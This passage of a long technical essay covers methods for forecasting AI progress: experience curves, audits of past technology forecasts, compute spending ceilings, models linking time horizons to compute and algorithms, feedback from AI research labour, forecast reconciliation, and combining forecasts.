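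Historical data contain few such changes. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that the Wright exponents they measured were close to a/g. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) added in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that a running total smooths out yearly changes in production. If production grows about 10% a year, the growth rate of the running total fluctuates less than a quarter as much as that of yearly production, so even a product with erratic sales provides a weak test.

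Lafond and colleagues compared Moore's law and Wright's law on 51 technologies and found Wright's law only slightly better. In the vast majority of cases, both forecasts missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. The researchers also gave Wright's law the actual figures for later production, which real forecasters don't have. Someone using it in 2026 to forecast costs in 2036 must first forecast ten years of production, and errors in that forecast could easily outweigh Wright's law's small advantage. For a forecaster who expects production to keep growing as before, Moore's law is simpler and nearly as accurate.

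The hindcasts offer little help if production growth is about to change, and the other evidence is mixed. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Stephan Alberth that found Wright's law far better than a time trend. They also cite work by Christopher Magee and others on fields where costs kept falling exponentially even though experience, measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially, which favours Moore's law. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because more production can lower costs through learning, but lower costs also attract buyers and raise production. A government that subsidises solar panels to make them cheaper is relying on learning, and a correlation between cost and production doesn't show how strong that effect is.

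AI forecasters face a similar choice between plotting capability against release date and plotting it against the computation used in training. The two plots give similar forecasts until training computation starts growing at a different rate.

### Audits of published forecasts

Hindcasts test rules that a researcher can apply mechanically. Other researchers have checked published forecasts against what happened. These audits cover expert judgement as well as trend extrapolation, but someone has to decide what each forecast meant and whether it came true.

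In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel to rate them. The panel had eight members from industry and universities, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that reviewed the exercise. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication correct. A plausible explanation is that computer components were already improving steadily and rapidly, so even a loose forecast of more and cheaper computing had a good chance of success.

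*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, an audit of the breakthrough technologies chosen by MIT's magazine *Technology Review*, supports the same conclusion. It judged the magazine's forecasts to be poor and suggested looking for future breakthroughs among technologies that have improved rapidly for decades, such as electronic components.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. But expert forecasts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The ranking of methods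 therefore depends on whether a forecast counts as correct if the event arrives ten years late. Disputes about the pace of AI are mostly about timing, which quantitative methods predicted better.

One weakness of the comparison, though, is that the experts and the quantitative forecasters were not all predicting the same events. People tend to use quantitative methods where good data exist, and those may be the easier cases. Fye and colleagues also had to interpret many forecasts before scoring them, especially those in government documents. Carie Mullins, a co-author, had described the audit in a 2012 report for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports the study's warning against vague forecasts without dates, measures or testable events.

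Military forecasts scored higher. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) examined forecasts from the 1990s about weapons and equipment in 2020 and judged them quite accurate. Their later summary for NATO, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), put the accuracy at 76% or better, depending on the definition of an accurate forecast. This figure isn't comparable with the panel's much lower one for Kahn and Wiener, because a forecast that armies will use more unmanned vehicles is much easier to satisfy than one that names a new invention and a date.

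Open Philanthropy looked for reliable audits of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that every audit it found, including these three, had serious limitations. Many long-range forecasts are too vague to score, few state how confident the forecaster was, and most audits lack a simple baseline for comparison. Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether 76% reflects skill, because a crude rule such as "current trends continue" might have scored just as well.

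Tsai and colleagues avoided the problem of vagueness by reviewing only studies that scored numerical forecasts on data not used to fit the models. No method was consistently best across the 25 studies. On patents for two welding technologies, an S-shaped curve did best for one and a standard time-series method for the other. One study tested a new "step and wait" model, in which progress comes in jumps, against established curves on 25 technologies and favoured the new model. Other studies favoured neural networks or equations that link an aircraft to its components.

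The researchers who ran the tests had invented several of the winning methods. Researchers can adjust their own method until it works, and they have less reason to take the same care with the others. Some tests also used very little data. In a study of light-emitting diodes, the researchers fitted three methods to four yearly observations and scored them on the next four. Such a result is weak evidence about which method to use on a different technology.

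The most direct comparison of experts and trends in the review is a 2021 study by Meng and colleagues, which scored both kinds of forecast on the costs of six energy technologies. Forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws were generally closer to the real costs than the experts' forecasts, but all the methods underestimated progress. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts slightly overestimated progress at horizons beyond 11 years, and Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too early as too late. So the record doesn't justify a general correction towards faster or slower progress.

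### From technology costs to AI

There is a reasonable case for applying these results to AI. Nagy and colleagues found that information technologies improved faster than chemicals or energy but followed the same kinds of curve. Forecasts about computing were unusually accurate in Albright's audit, as were forecasts about computers and robots in the audit by Fye and colleagues. But inferring future AI capabilities from past costs has four weaknesses.

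People tend to keep long records of products that succeeded. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13, including nuclear power and crude oil, because their costs showed no statistically significant improvement. They applied this filter to each complete series, using data that a forecaster at the time would not have had. A technology whose cost fell for 15 years and then rose for 15 would probably have been removed, so the sample would omit the large errors made by extrapolating the fall. Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias in their own data, which come from the same set.

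Such a filter can miss reversals like the one in coal power. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, found that the cost of building American coal plants fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990 and then levelled off. A forecaster who extrapolated almost seven decades of falling costs in 1970 would have got the direction wrong for the next twenty years. Pollution controls caused at least part of the reversal, and the cost series contained no sign that they were coming. The right comparison for judging how long AI progress will last is with every technology that was once improving quickly, including those that later stalled.

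A cost series tracks the price of the same product as it gets cheaper, while the time horizon and the ECI track the best available system as it becomes able to do new things. The closest AI equivalent of the cost data would be the price of reaching a fixed level of ability, and a good record of forecasting that price would not show when a new ability will appear. Percentage errors suit prices but are meaningless on the ECI's scale.

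Farmer and Lafond had a milder version of this problem, since the televisions in their data were much better at the end of the series than at the start. They argue that cleaner data would probably make the forecasts look more accurate. Their argument is reassuring about cost forecasts, but it doesn't help with a scale whose units depend on the choice of test questions.

METR's measurements cover only about seven years, which could make forecasts from them very uncertain if time horizons behave like the most volatile costs. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster also had larger yearly shocks. The fastest was DNA sequencing, whose cost more than halved each year, with a K of 0.83. With that K and seven yearly changes, the error formula gives a typical error three years ahead of 2.1 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about eight. Correlation between neighbouring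 years would increase this error further.

Over three years, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives a time horizon 29 times as long as a doubling time of seven months does. That gap is about 1.6 typical errors. If AI capability is as erratic as the cost of sequencing was, a forecaster who trusted either trend would have to treat the other as quite possible. Time horizons may be steadier, but seven years of data are too few to establish that.

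A hindcast contains much less independent evidence than its number of forecasts suggests. Farmer and Lafond made 8,212 forecasts from 53 technologies, but forecasts for the same product from 1990 and 1991 share most of their data and most of the later shocks, so they tend to be wrong together. Long series also dominate the count. American milk, with 79 years of data, supplies 2,701 of the forecasts, a third of the total. Farmer and Lafond found that giving each technology equal weight left the main pattern unchanged, and they used simulations to account for the overlap within each series.

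Overlap between technologies is harder to deal with. Thirty-nine of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals, and many of their data series come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. Plastics and solvents share raw materials, customers and economic booms. The series from that book end by 1972, so they miss the 1973 oil shock, which would have tested every petrochemical forecast at once.

A standard formula gives a rough measure of the loss. If *n* errors have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information about the average error as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent errors. For 53 technologies, that is between eight and nine independent errors if the correlation is 0.1, and fewer than five if it is 0.2. Nobody has published the correlation for these data, so the figures are illustrative, but even a modest correlation removes most of the apparent sample. Nagy and colleagues,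 Farmer and Lafond, and Lafond and colleagues also all drew mainly on the same database, so their agreement does not amount to three independent confirmations.

Researchers could avoid the step from costs to capabilities by running hindcasts on AI measurements alone, but they would have very few independent tests. Using more benchmarks doesn't add many, because one strong new model raises scores on most of them at once. Suppose a researcher fits each rule to three years of METR's data and forecasts two years ahead. The data from 2019 to 2026 allow only two forecasts whose target periods don't overlap, one for 2024 and one for 2026. If two rules were equally good, one or the other would still win both tests half the time.

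## Trends tied together by causes and limits

AI measurements allow too few independent tests of forecasting methods on past data to show which trend to trust. But a forecaster can also ask why a quantity has been growing. If the cause is about to change, the trend will probably change too. A forecaster should also override a trend if it would have to exceed a physical limit or violate an accounting identity to continue. An accounting identity is an equation that is true by definition, such as a total equalling the sum of its parts.

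### Forecasting from a driver

Wright's law is a driver-based rule, because it ties cost to production. The same approach works for any outcome that has grown at a steady multiple, c, of its driver's growth rate:

future growth of the outcome = c × future growth of the driver

Suppose time horizons have grown by 1.7 doublings a year while the computation behind them has grown by 2 doublings a year, so c is 0.85. If growth in computation slows to one doubling a year, the forecast growth in horizons falls to 0.85 doublings a year, and their doubling time rises from 7 months to 14.

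The adjusted forecast beats a plain extrapolation only if c stays the same after the driver changes and if the forecaster knows more about the driver's future than about the outcome's. Computation meets the second condition, because companies order chips and build data centres long before they use them. The first condition is harder to confirm, because two quantities that have both grown steadily will show a steady ratio whether or not one caused the other.

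### Spending limits

Spending on AI is a clear example of a limit. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about 3x a year.

The United States produces roughly $32 trillion of goods and services a year, so Anthropic's spending is already about 0.12% of national output. The table shows when that spending would reach larger shares if it kept growing at 4x a year, or at OpenAI's slower rate. Economic growth would delay the dates by a few months at most.

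| Share of US output | Growth of 4x a year | Growth of 3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | early 2028 | mid-2028 |
| 10% | late 2029 | mid-2030 |
| 100% | mid-2031 | late 2032 |

AI spending and all other spending must add up to total output. If all three keep growing at their recent rates, they will no longer add up by the early 2030s, and AI would be crowding out housing, food and defence well before then. World output is almost four times US output, but using it as the ceiling delays this by only about a year.

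Because the growth is so fast, the date the trend reaches the ceiling depends little on the ceiling's exact level. At 4x a year, a tenfold error in the ceiling moves the date by 20 months. A ceiling is therefore useful for ruling out long extrapolations, but it gives only the latest date at which the trend could end.

Even if spending stopped growing, capability could still increase, because the same budget would buy more computation as chips became cheaper, and better algorithms would get more from each unit of computation.

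### Two predictions that compute growth would slow

In May 2018 OpenAI reported that the computation used in the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold in six years, doubling about every three and a half months. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how long anyone could pay for this:

1. The computation in the largest experiment was growing about tenfold a year.
2. The price of a unit of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
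3. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system that held the record, had cost about $10 million.
4. The United States had spent about 1% of its output on the Manhattan Project, and the same share in 2018 would have been $200 billion.
5. Going from $10 million to $200 billion takes 4.3 tenfold steps, or five to six years.

Carey made a small conversion error in the second step, and correcting it gives 4.5 to 5.5 years. A private company able to spend $20 billion would have reached its limit sooner, after about 3.5 to 4.5 years by Carey's figures. Specialised chips that made computation another thousand times cheaper would have added three or four years. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years unless economic output began growing tenfold a year, and stressed that it might stop earlier.

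*AI and Compute*, a 2022 report by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), repeated the exercise. On the old trend, one model would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. If the computation available per dollar doubled every two years, that date would move only to May 2027. Chips would run out even sooner, because by the end of 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years.

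Both reports were right that the trend had to end, but it ended long before reaching these limits. A 2021 forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, argued that the trend had stopped at about the time OpenAI published it. CSET also noticed that GPT-3 and later models had fallen below the trend line. If the trend had continued from AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run today would use more than 10³² operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶, less than a millionth as many.

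Training computation once grew about 11x a year, but Epoch AI estimates that it has grown roughly 5x a year since 2020. The new rate could not have been predicted from spending limits, and someone who knew only that the earlier trend had to break might have expected a much sharper slowdown.

CSET was less successful at predicting how slower compute growth would affect AI. It expected progress to continue, but thought algorithms were improving too slowly to compensate. Its evidence came from image recognition, where the computation needed to match a 2012 system had fallen to one twenty-fifth in six years. That is an efficiency gain of about 1.7x a year, and offsetting a drop in compute growth from 11.5x to 5x would have required about 4x. Recent estimates for language models range from 3.5x to 10x a year. Image recognition and language modeling may never have been comparable, though, and CSET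 warned that efficiency gains vary widely between applications.

People also disagreed about what the fast growth had meant. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, replied to OpenAI's figures by arguing that rapidly rising inputs are usually a reason for pessimism. In other sciences, people tend to take soaring research spending as a sign that discoveries are getting more expensive. On this reading, a slowdown in compute growth should slow progress a great deal, because progress had depended on ever larger inputs.

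### Time horizons as a function of compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned that dependence into a forecast. They distinguish training compute, C, which developers use to train a model, from experimental compute, E, which they use to test research ideas. A is a multiplier for the quality of algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. The time horizon, Y, is some function F of effective compute:

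Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, this ratio levels off once A^β rises as fast as E^λ. Algorithms then improve λ/β times as fast as experimental compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of any adjustment to this path takes only months.

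Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Writing g for a growth rate, the horizon grows at

g(Y) = γ × (g(C) + g(A))

If developers divide their research computation between training and experiments in constant proportions, C and E both grow at the same rate, g. Substituting the result for algorithms gives

g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

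Horizon growth is therefore proportional to compute growth as long as γ is constant. Whitfill and colleagues argue that γ was constant from 2019 to 2025 because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates. They use estimates of about 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, so each doubling of compute brings about 0.89 doublings of the time horizon. Halving compute growth would double the horizon's doubling time. Going from 16 hours to 1,024 hours takes 42 months at seven months per doubling, but would take seven years if compute growth halved.

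#### The Llama and Qwen test

If γ is constant, models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of computation should lie on a straight line when horizon and computation are both plotted on logarithmic scales, and the slope should be the same for every model family. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores and measured some Llama horizons directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

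A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, across about four orders of magnitude of compute. The points levelled off slightly at the top, possibly because Meta trained Llama models of every size on the same data, so the ratio of data to model size varied between models. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 95%. With a γ of 0.454, ten times as much training compute multiplies the horizon by only 2.8, so most growth in horizons has to come from very large increases in compute or from better algorithms.

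Whitfill and colleagues don't consider evidence from two families decisive. The test also covers only the link from training compute to horizon. It can't show whether experiments drive algorithmic progress, because the algorithms within each family stay fixed.

#### The effect on forecasts

One forecast of horizons uses OpenAI's projections of its computing budget to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. In these projections, growth stays near its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. This moves the forecast date for a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the date is seven years later than if the historical trend continued. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after the slowdown.

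The delays grow if returns to computation diminish, and the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data may be a sign that they do. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ decline, a one-week horizon arrived seven years late instead of two. They call the scenario illustrative, and it depends on a budget that OpenAI can revise. Still, two forecasters can agree on every past measurement and differ by four years because only one expects growth in computation to slow.

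### How much progress comes from algorithms

AI developers might rely on better algorithms instead of more computation. On a logarithmic scale, growth in computation and growth in algorithmic efficiency add up to growth in effective compute, so a forecaster can calculate each one's share of that growth. The table is based on an assumed 5x annual growth in training compute.

| Source | Efficiency gain per year | Algorithms' share of growth |
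|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5x | 44% |
| Ho and colleagues | about 6x | 53% |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10x | 59% |

Whitfill and colleagues calculated their figure from METR's time horizons, with a 95% interval of about 2x to 37x. The sixfold estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which Anson Ho and colleagues used the combined benchmark scale behind the ECI. They describe their estimate as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to algorithms.

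Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also emphasises algorithms. On 4 December 2026 he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), his evidence includes the figure of 10²⁶ operations, which applies even to some models that set new records. One commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum discussion of the announcement, pointed out that the figure covers "most" models, so the very largest may have used more.

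Kaplan also compared capability with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further on tasks. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the same pattern in OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss but scored only 137.

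The gains at constant loss came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward its successes. This is better evidence against the view that pretraining alone drives gains than against the view that computation does, because reinforcement learning also uses computation.

Pretraining loss would also have been a poor driver to forecast from in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models, on a logarithmic scale, had fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as between 2022 and 2025. Radar Digital notes that measures of capability didn't speed up to match. A forecaster who multiplied the new rate of decline by the old value of c would have predicted that capability would improve about seven times as fast as before.

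Kaplan's statement is compatible with the Whitfill model. In that model, with a λ/β of 0.95, algorithms contribute 49% of the growth in effective compute, but compute causes all of it because the algorithms come from experiments that use compute. Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The disagreement is about what produces better algorithms, so even if algorithms account for most recent gains, a compute slowdown could still delay AI progress as much as Whitfill and colleagues predict.

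### Whether research labour can replace computation

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that leaving researchers out of the model is open to dispute and that it rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without extra computation.

The paper's appendix adds labour, L, by replacing E with E^(1 − α) × L^α. With α estimated at 0.67 and OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth would slow horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so human hiring hardly changes the result. AI labour could grow much faster, though. In the same equation, if compute growth fell from 5x a year to 2.2x, research labour would have to grow about 8x a year to keep horizons on their old trend.

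Recent data are hard to reconcile with strict proportionality between horizon growth and compute growth. METR's estimated doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, so horizon growth nearly doubled. Under the basic model, compute growth would also have to nearly double on a logarithmic scale, from 5x a year to about 23x. Anthropic's spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, so chips would have to deliver around six times as much computation per dollar each year. Part of the change came from METR's new tasks, but even its January estimate of a 131-day doubling time would require compute growth of about 14x a year.

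Something besides the amount of computation must therefore have changed. One candidate is AI labour, which METR considered the main cause of Anthropic's roughly twofold speed-up, though two other writers dispute that.

Karthik Tadepalli accepts that AI helped but thinks METR overstated how much. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes researchers twice as productive and the company also doubles their computation, progress doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the gain. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more computation. Allowing for this extra computation cuts AI's share of the speed-up from 80% to less than half. However, Tadepalli infers the increase from incentives, and Anthropic has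 not published how much computation it uses for research.

The forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* proposes a different cause, which is that Anthropic may have gained from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were too weak at the time to be a plausible cause. Anthropic's scores showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025.

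More data could distinguish between these explanations. If Anthropic only caught up on a technique, its progress should continue at the new rate. If AI labour caused the speed-up, progress should keep getting faster as the models improve, and competitors with equally good coding agents should speed up too.

### Davidson's feedback loop

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two questions that people often run together. One is how soon AI will fully automate AI research. The other is whether progress would then keep accelerating, even with a fixed amount of computation. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, divides the process into three stages:

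1. Higher capability provides more research labour.
2. More research labour increases total research effort, unless a shortage of computation for experiments gets in the way.
3. More research effort leads to higher capability, and the loop begins again.

The appendix to the Whitfill model makes it possible to put rough numbers on this loop. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency increases research labour by s doublings. With computation fixed, progress accelerates if

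s × α × (λ/β) > 1

The three factors correspond to Davidson's three stages. With α at 0.67 and λ/β at 0.95, s has to exceed about 1.6, so each doubling of efficiency would have to roughly triple research labour. Below that value, AI still speeds up research, but the extra labour can't keep up with the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The estimates of α and λ/β come from a period when people did nearly all the research, and α could fall if AI supplied far more labour than the available computation could put to use.

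Davidson updated most on the link from capability to labour, because research labour at Anthropic appeared to have grown a great deal while the company's capability scores had risen by only about two years' worth of progress. Davidson updated only slightly on the link from labour to effort. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled even though growth in its training compute did not speed up. This counts against the most extreme bottleneck view, that extra labour is almost useless without faster compute growth. It doesn't test the more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

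Davidson had put this more strongly six days earlier, writing that the speed-up ruled out strong bottleneck views held by some economists. The revised version adds that METR had redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

On the last link, from effort to capability, Davidson became a little more optimistic about the returns to research, because part of the recent speed-up seemed to come from progress getting easier. The three judgements depend on one another, since someone who doubts that AI supplied much labour has to explain the faster progress by higher returns to effort or by faster growth in other inputs, such as staff and experimental compute. Overall, Davidson thinks the evidence favours accelerating progress, but that progress might still not accelerate.

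Some algorithms improve efficiency much more in large training runs than in small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency by 1.1x in a small training run and by 4x in one 100,000 times larger. Researchers with a fixed amount of computation would never reach the larger gain. Some apparent algorithmic progress would then come from growing computation, as in the Whitfill model. Davidson expects the effect to be small, because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and computation grows little in that time. He asks them to publish the data that would show how large the effect is.

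Gains also shrink at each step of a chain like this one. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6x speed-up in engineering produced only a 1.15x to 1.2x speed-up in overall AI progress. Engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to algorithms, and algorithms are only part of AI progress. A forecaster who applied the engineering speed-up directly to the capability trend would overstate its effect several times over.

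### Making forecasts add up

When a forecaster has separate forecasts for quantities linked by an identity and no reason to discard any of the forecasts, forecast reconciliation can adjust them all just enough to satisfy the identity. Economists have used the same idea since the 1940s to make national accounts balance.

Suppose that two companies make up a market. One forecaster expects total revenue of $200 billion next year, while forecasts for the two companies are $90 billion and $80 billion. The parts add up to $170 billion, leaving a gap of $30 billion. Least-squares reconciliation looks for new values T, A and B that minimise

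(T − 200)²/w₁ + (A − 90)²/w₂ + (B − 80)²/w₃

subject to T = A + B. Each w is the expected squared error of the original forecast, so moving a reliable forecast costs more than moving an unreliable one. The solution shares out the gap in proportion to the w values:

T = 200 − 30 × w₁/(w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

A = 90 + 30 × w₂/(w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

B = 80 + 30 × w₃/(w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

The table compares a case in which all three forecasts have equal errors with one in which the forecast for company B is typically off by $20 billion and the other two by $10 billion. In the second case, the squared errors are 400 for company B and 100 for each of the other two.

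| | Original forecast | Equal errors | Company B less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 200 | 190 | 195 |
| Company A | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Company B | 80 | 90 | 100 |

In the last column, company B absorbs $20 billion of the gap because its forecast is the least reliable. For larger sets of forecasts, statisticians write the solution with matrices:

ỹ = S (SᵀW⁻¹S)⁻¹ SᵀW⁻¹ ŷ

Here ŷ is the list of original forecasts, ỹ is the adjusted list, S records which components make up each total, and W holds the expected squared errors and any tendency of the forecasts to err in the same direction.

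Reconciliation assumes that no forecast is systematically too high or too low. If the total was right but the forecast for company A had left out a new product, reconciliation would still raise the forecast for company B, because it spreads the error across the forecasts without identifying which one is wrong.

Reconciliation also can't show which causal explanation is right. Suppose a forecaster expects effective compute to grow by 4.9 doublings a year, with 2.3 from computation and 2.6 from algorithms. These rates already add up, so reconciliation doesn't change them. If growth in computation then halves and experiments drive algorithmic progress, as in the Whitfill model, algorithmic progress halves too, and the total falls to about 2.5 doublings a year. If research labour drives algorithmic progress instead and keeps growing, the total falls only to about 3.8. After three years the two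 forecasts of effective compute differ by a factor of about 15, although both satisfy the identity exactly. To tell which is right, a forecaster needs data from a period when computation and research labour grew at clearly different rates.

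## Averaging and damping conflicting forecasts

Conflicting forecasts are usually of the same quantity. A forecaster who can't tell which trend is right may average the forecasts or damp the steeper trend. Researchers have tested both methods on large collections of economic and business data. Forecast reconciliation deals with a different problem, in which forecasts of different quantities have to add up.

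### The best weights for two forecasts

Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, credits the first general mathematical treatment of combination to Reid, in 1968, and to J. M. Bates and Clive Granger, in 1969. Bates and Granger considered two unbiased forecasts, meaning that neither is too high or too low on average. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the typical sizes of their errors and ρ the correlation between those errors. If the first forecast gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the expected squared error of the combination is

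V(w) = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

The best weight is at the bottom of this curve, where its slope is zero:

2wσ₁² − 2(1 − w)σ₂² + 2(1 − 2w)ρσ₁σ₂ = 0

Solving for w gives

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The table applies the formula to one forecast with a typical error of 1 and another with a typical error of 2.

| Correlation | Weight on the better forecast | Weight on the worse forecast | Typical error, best weights | Typical error, equal weights |
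|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.89 | 1.43 |

When the worse forecast's typical error is twice the better one's and their errors are uncorrelated, the worse forecast should still get a fifth of the weight, because its errors partly cancel those of the better one. At a correlation of 0.5 its weight falls to zero. At 0.8 its weight is negative, because the two forecasts usually miss in the same direction and the worse one misses by more. If the better forecast is then 10 and the worse one is 13, both are probably too high, so the best combination is 9, below both. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that both weights lie between 0 and 1 only if the correlation is less than the smaller typical error divided by the larger, which is one half here.

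Extrapolations of the same series tend to have highly correlated errors. A trend fitted to METR's time horizons since 2019 and one fitted since 2024 share all the recent data, and an unexpected slowdown would make both too high. Averaging in more such forecasts helps little, as with overlapping hindcasts. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten equally accurate forecasts reduces the typical error by only 9% compared with using one.

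### The forecast combination puzzle

In practice nobody knows σ₁, σ₂ or ρ, so forecasters estimate them from past errors. Weights estimated this way often do worse than a simple average. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 50 years of research and found that most explanations centre on errors in estimating the weights.

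Claeskens and colleagues showed how these errors do their damage. Let D be the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. If the estimated weight is right on average and independent of the forecasts, the expected squared error is

V(w*) + D × (variance of the estimated weight)

Equal weights have no estimation error, but they are usually not the best weights. Their expected squared error is

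V(w*) + D × (½ − w*)²

Comparing the two expressions shows that equal weights are more accurate whenever the typical error in the estimated weight is larger than the distance between the best weight and one half.

Suppose two trend forecasts have typical errors of 1 and 1.1, with a correlation of 0.8. The best weight on the first is 0.73, so equal weights are off by 0.23. If we instead estimate the weight from ten independent past forecasts, its typical error is about 0.46, twice that of equal weights. The table uses a large-sample approximation for the estimated weights.

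| Choice of weights | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| All weight on the better forecast | 1.00 |
| Equal weights | 0.99 |
| Best possible weights | 0.97 |
| Weights estimated from 10 past forecasts | 1.06 |
| Weights estimated from 40 past forecasts | 0.99 |

Even perfect weights would improve on equal ones by only about 2.5%, and a forecaster needs about 40 past forecasts to estimate weights that do as well as equal weights. With ten, the weighted combination does worse than the better forecast alone. METR's data allow only two separate tests of a two-year forecast, which is too few to estimate useful weights for AI trend forecasts from their track record.

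Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, reached the same explanation through simulations. They also support the common advice to ignore the correlation when estimating weights. The formula then reduces to σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²), which gives 0.55 in this example. This weight is not the best one, but it can't be negative, and the forecaster has one less quantity to estimate. Structural breaks are another reason to use simple weights, because weights learned before a break may favour the method that suited the old trend.

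*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) offers a different explanation. Forecasters usually fit each model first and choose the weights afterwards. The paper shows that standard accuracy tests can easily miss a real advantage of such combinations over equal weights. More efficient estimation, where it is feasible, avoids the problem. If this explanation is right, some of the studies behind the puzzle failed to detect real gains.

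Neither explanation justifies equal weights when one forecast is clearly worse. In the first example, with errors of 1 and 2 and no correlation, the best weight is 0.3 away from one half, and a handful of past forecasts would be enough to estimate a weight that does better than a simple average.

### Results from forecasting competitions

The best-known tests of combination are the M competitions, named after the statistician Spyros Makridakis, in which forecasters predict hidden values of many real time series. The first, published in 1982, used 1,001 series, and a simple average outperformed the individual methods it combined. But in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1983), Winkler and Makridakis tried five ways of estimating weights and found that two beat the simple average.

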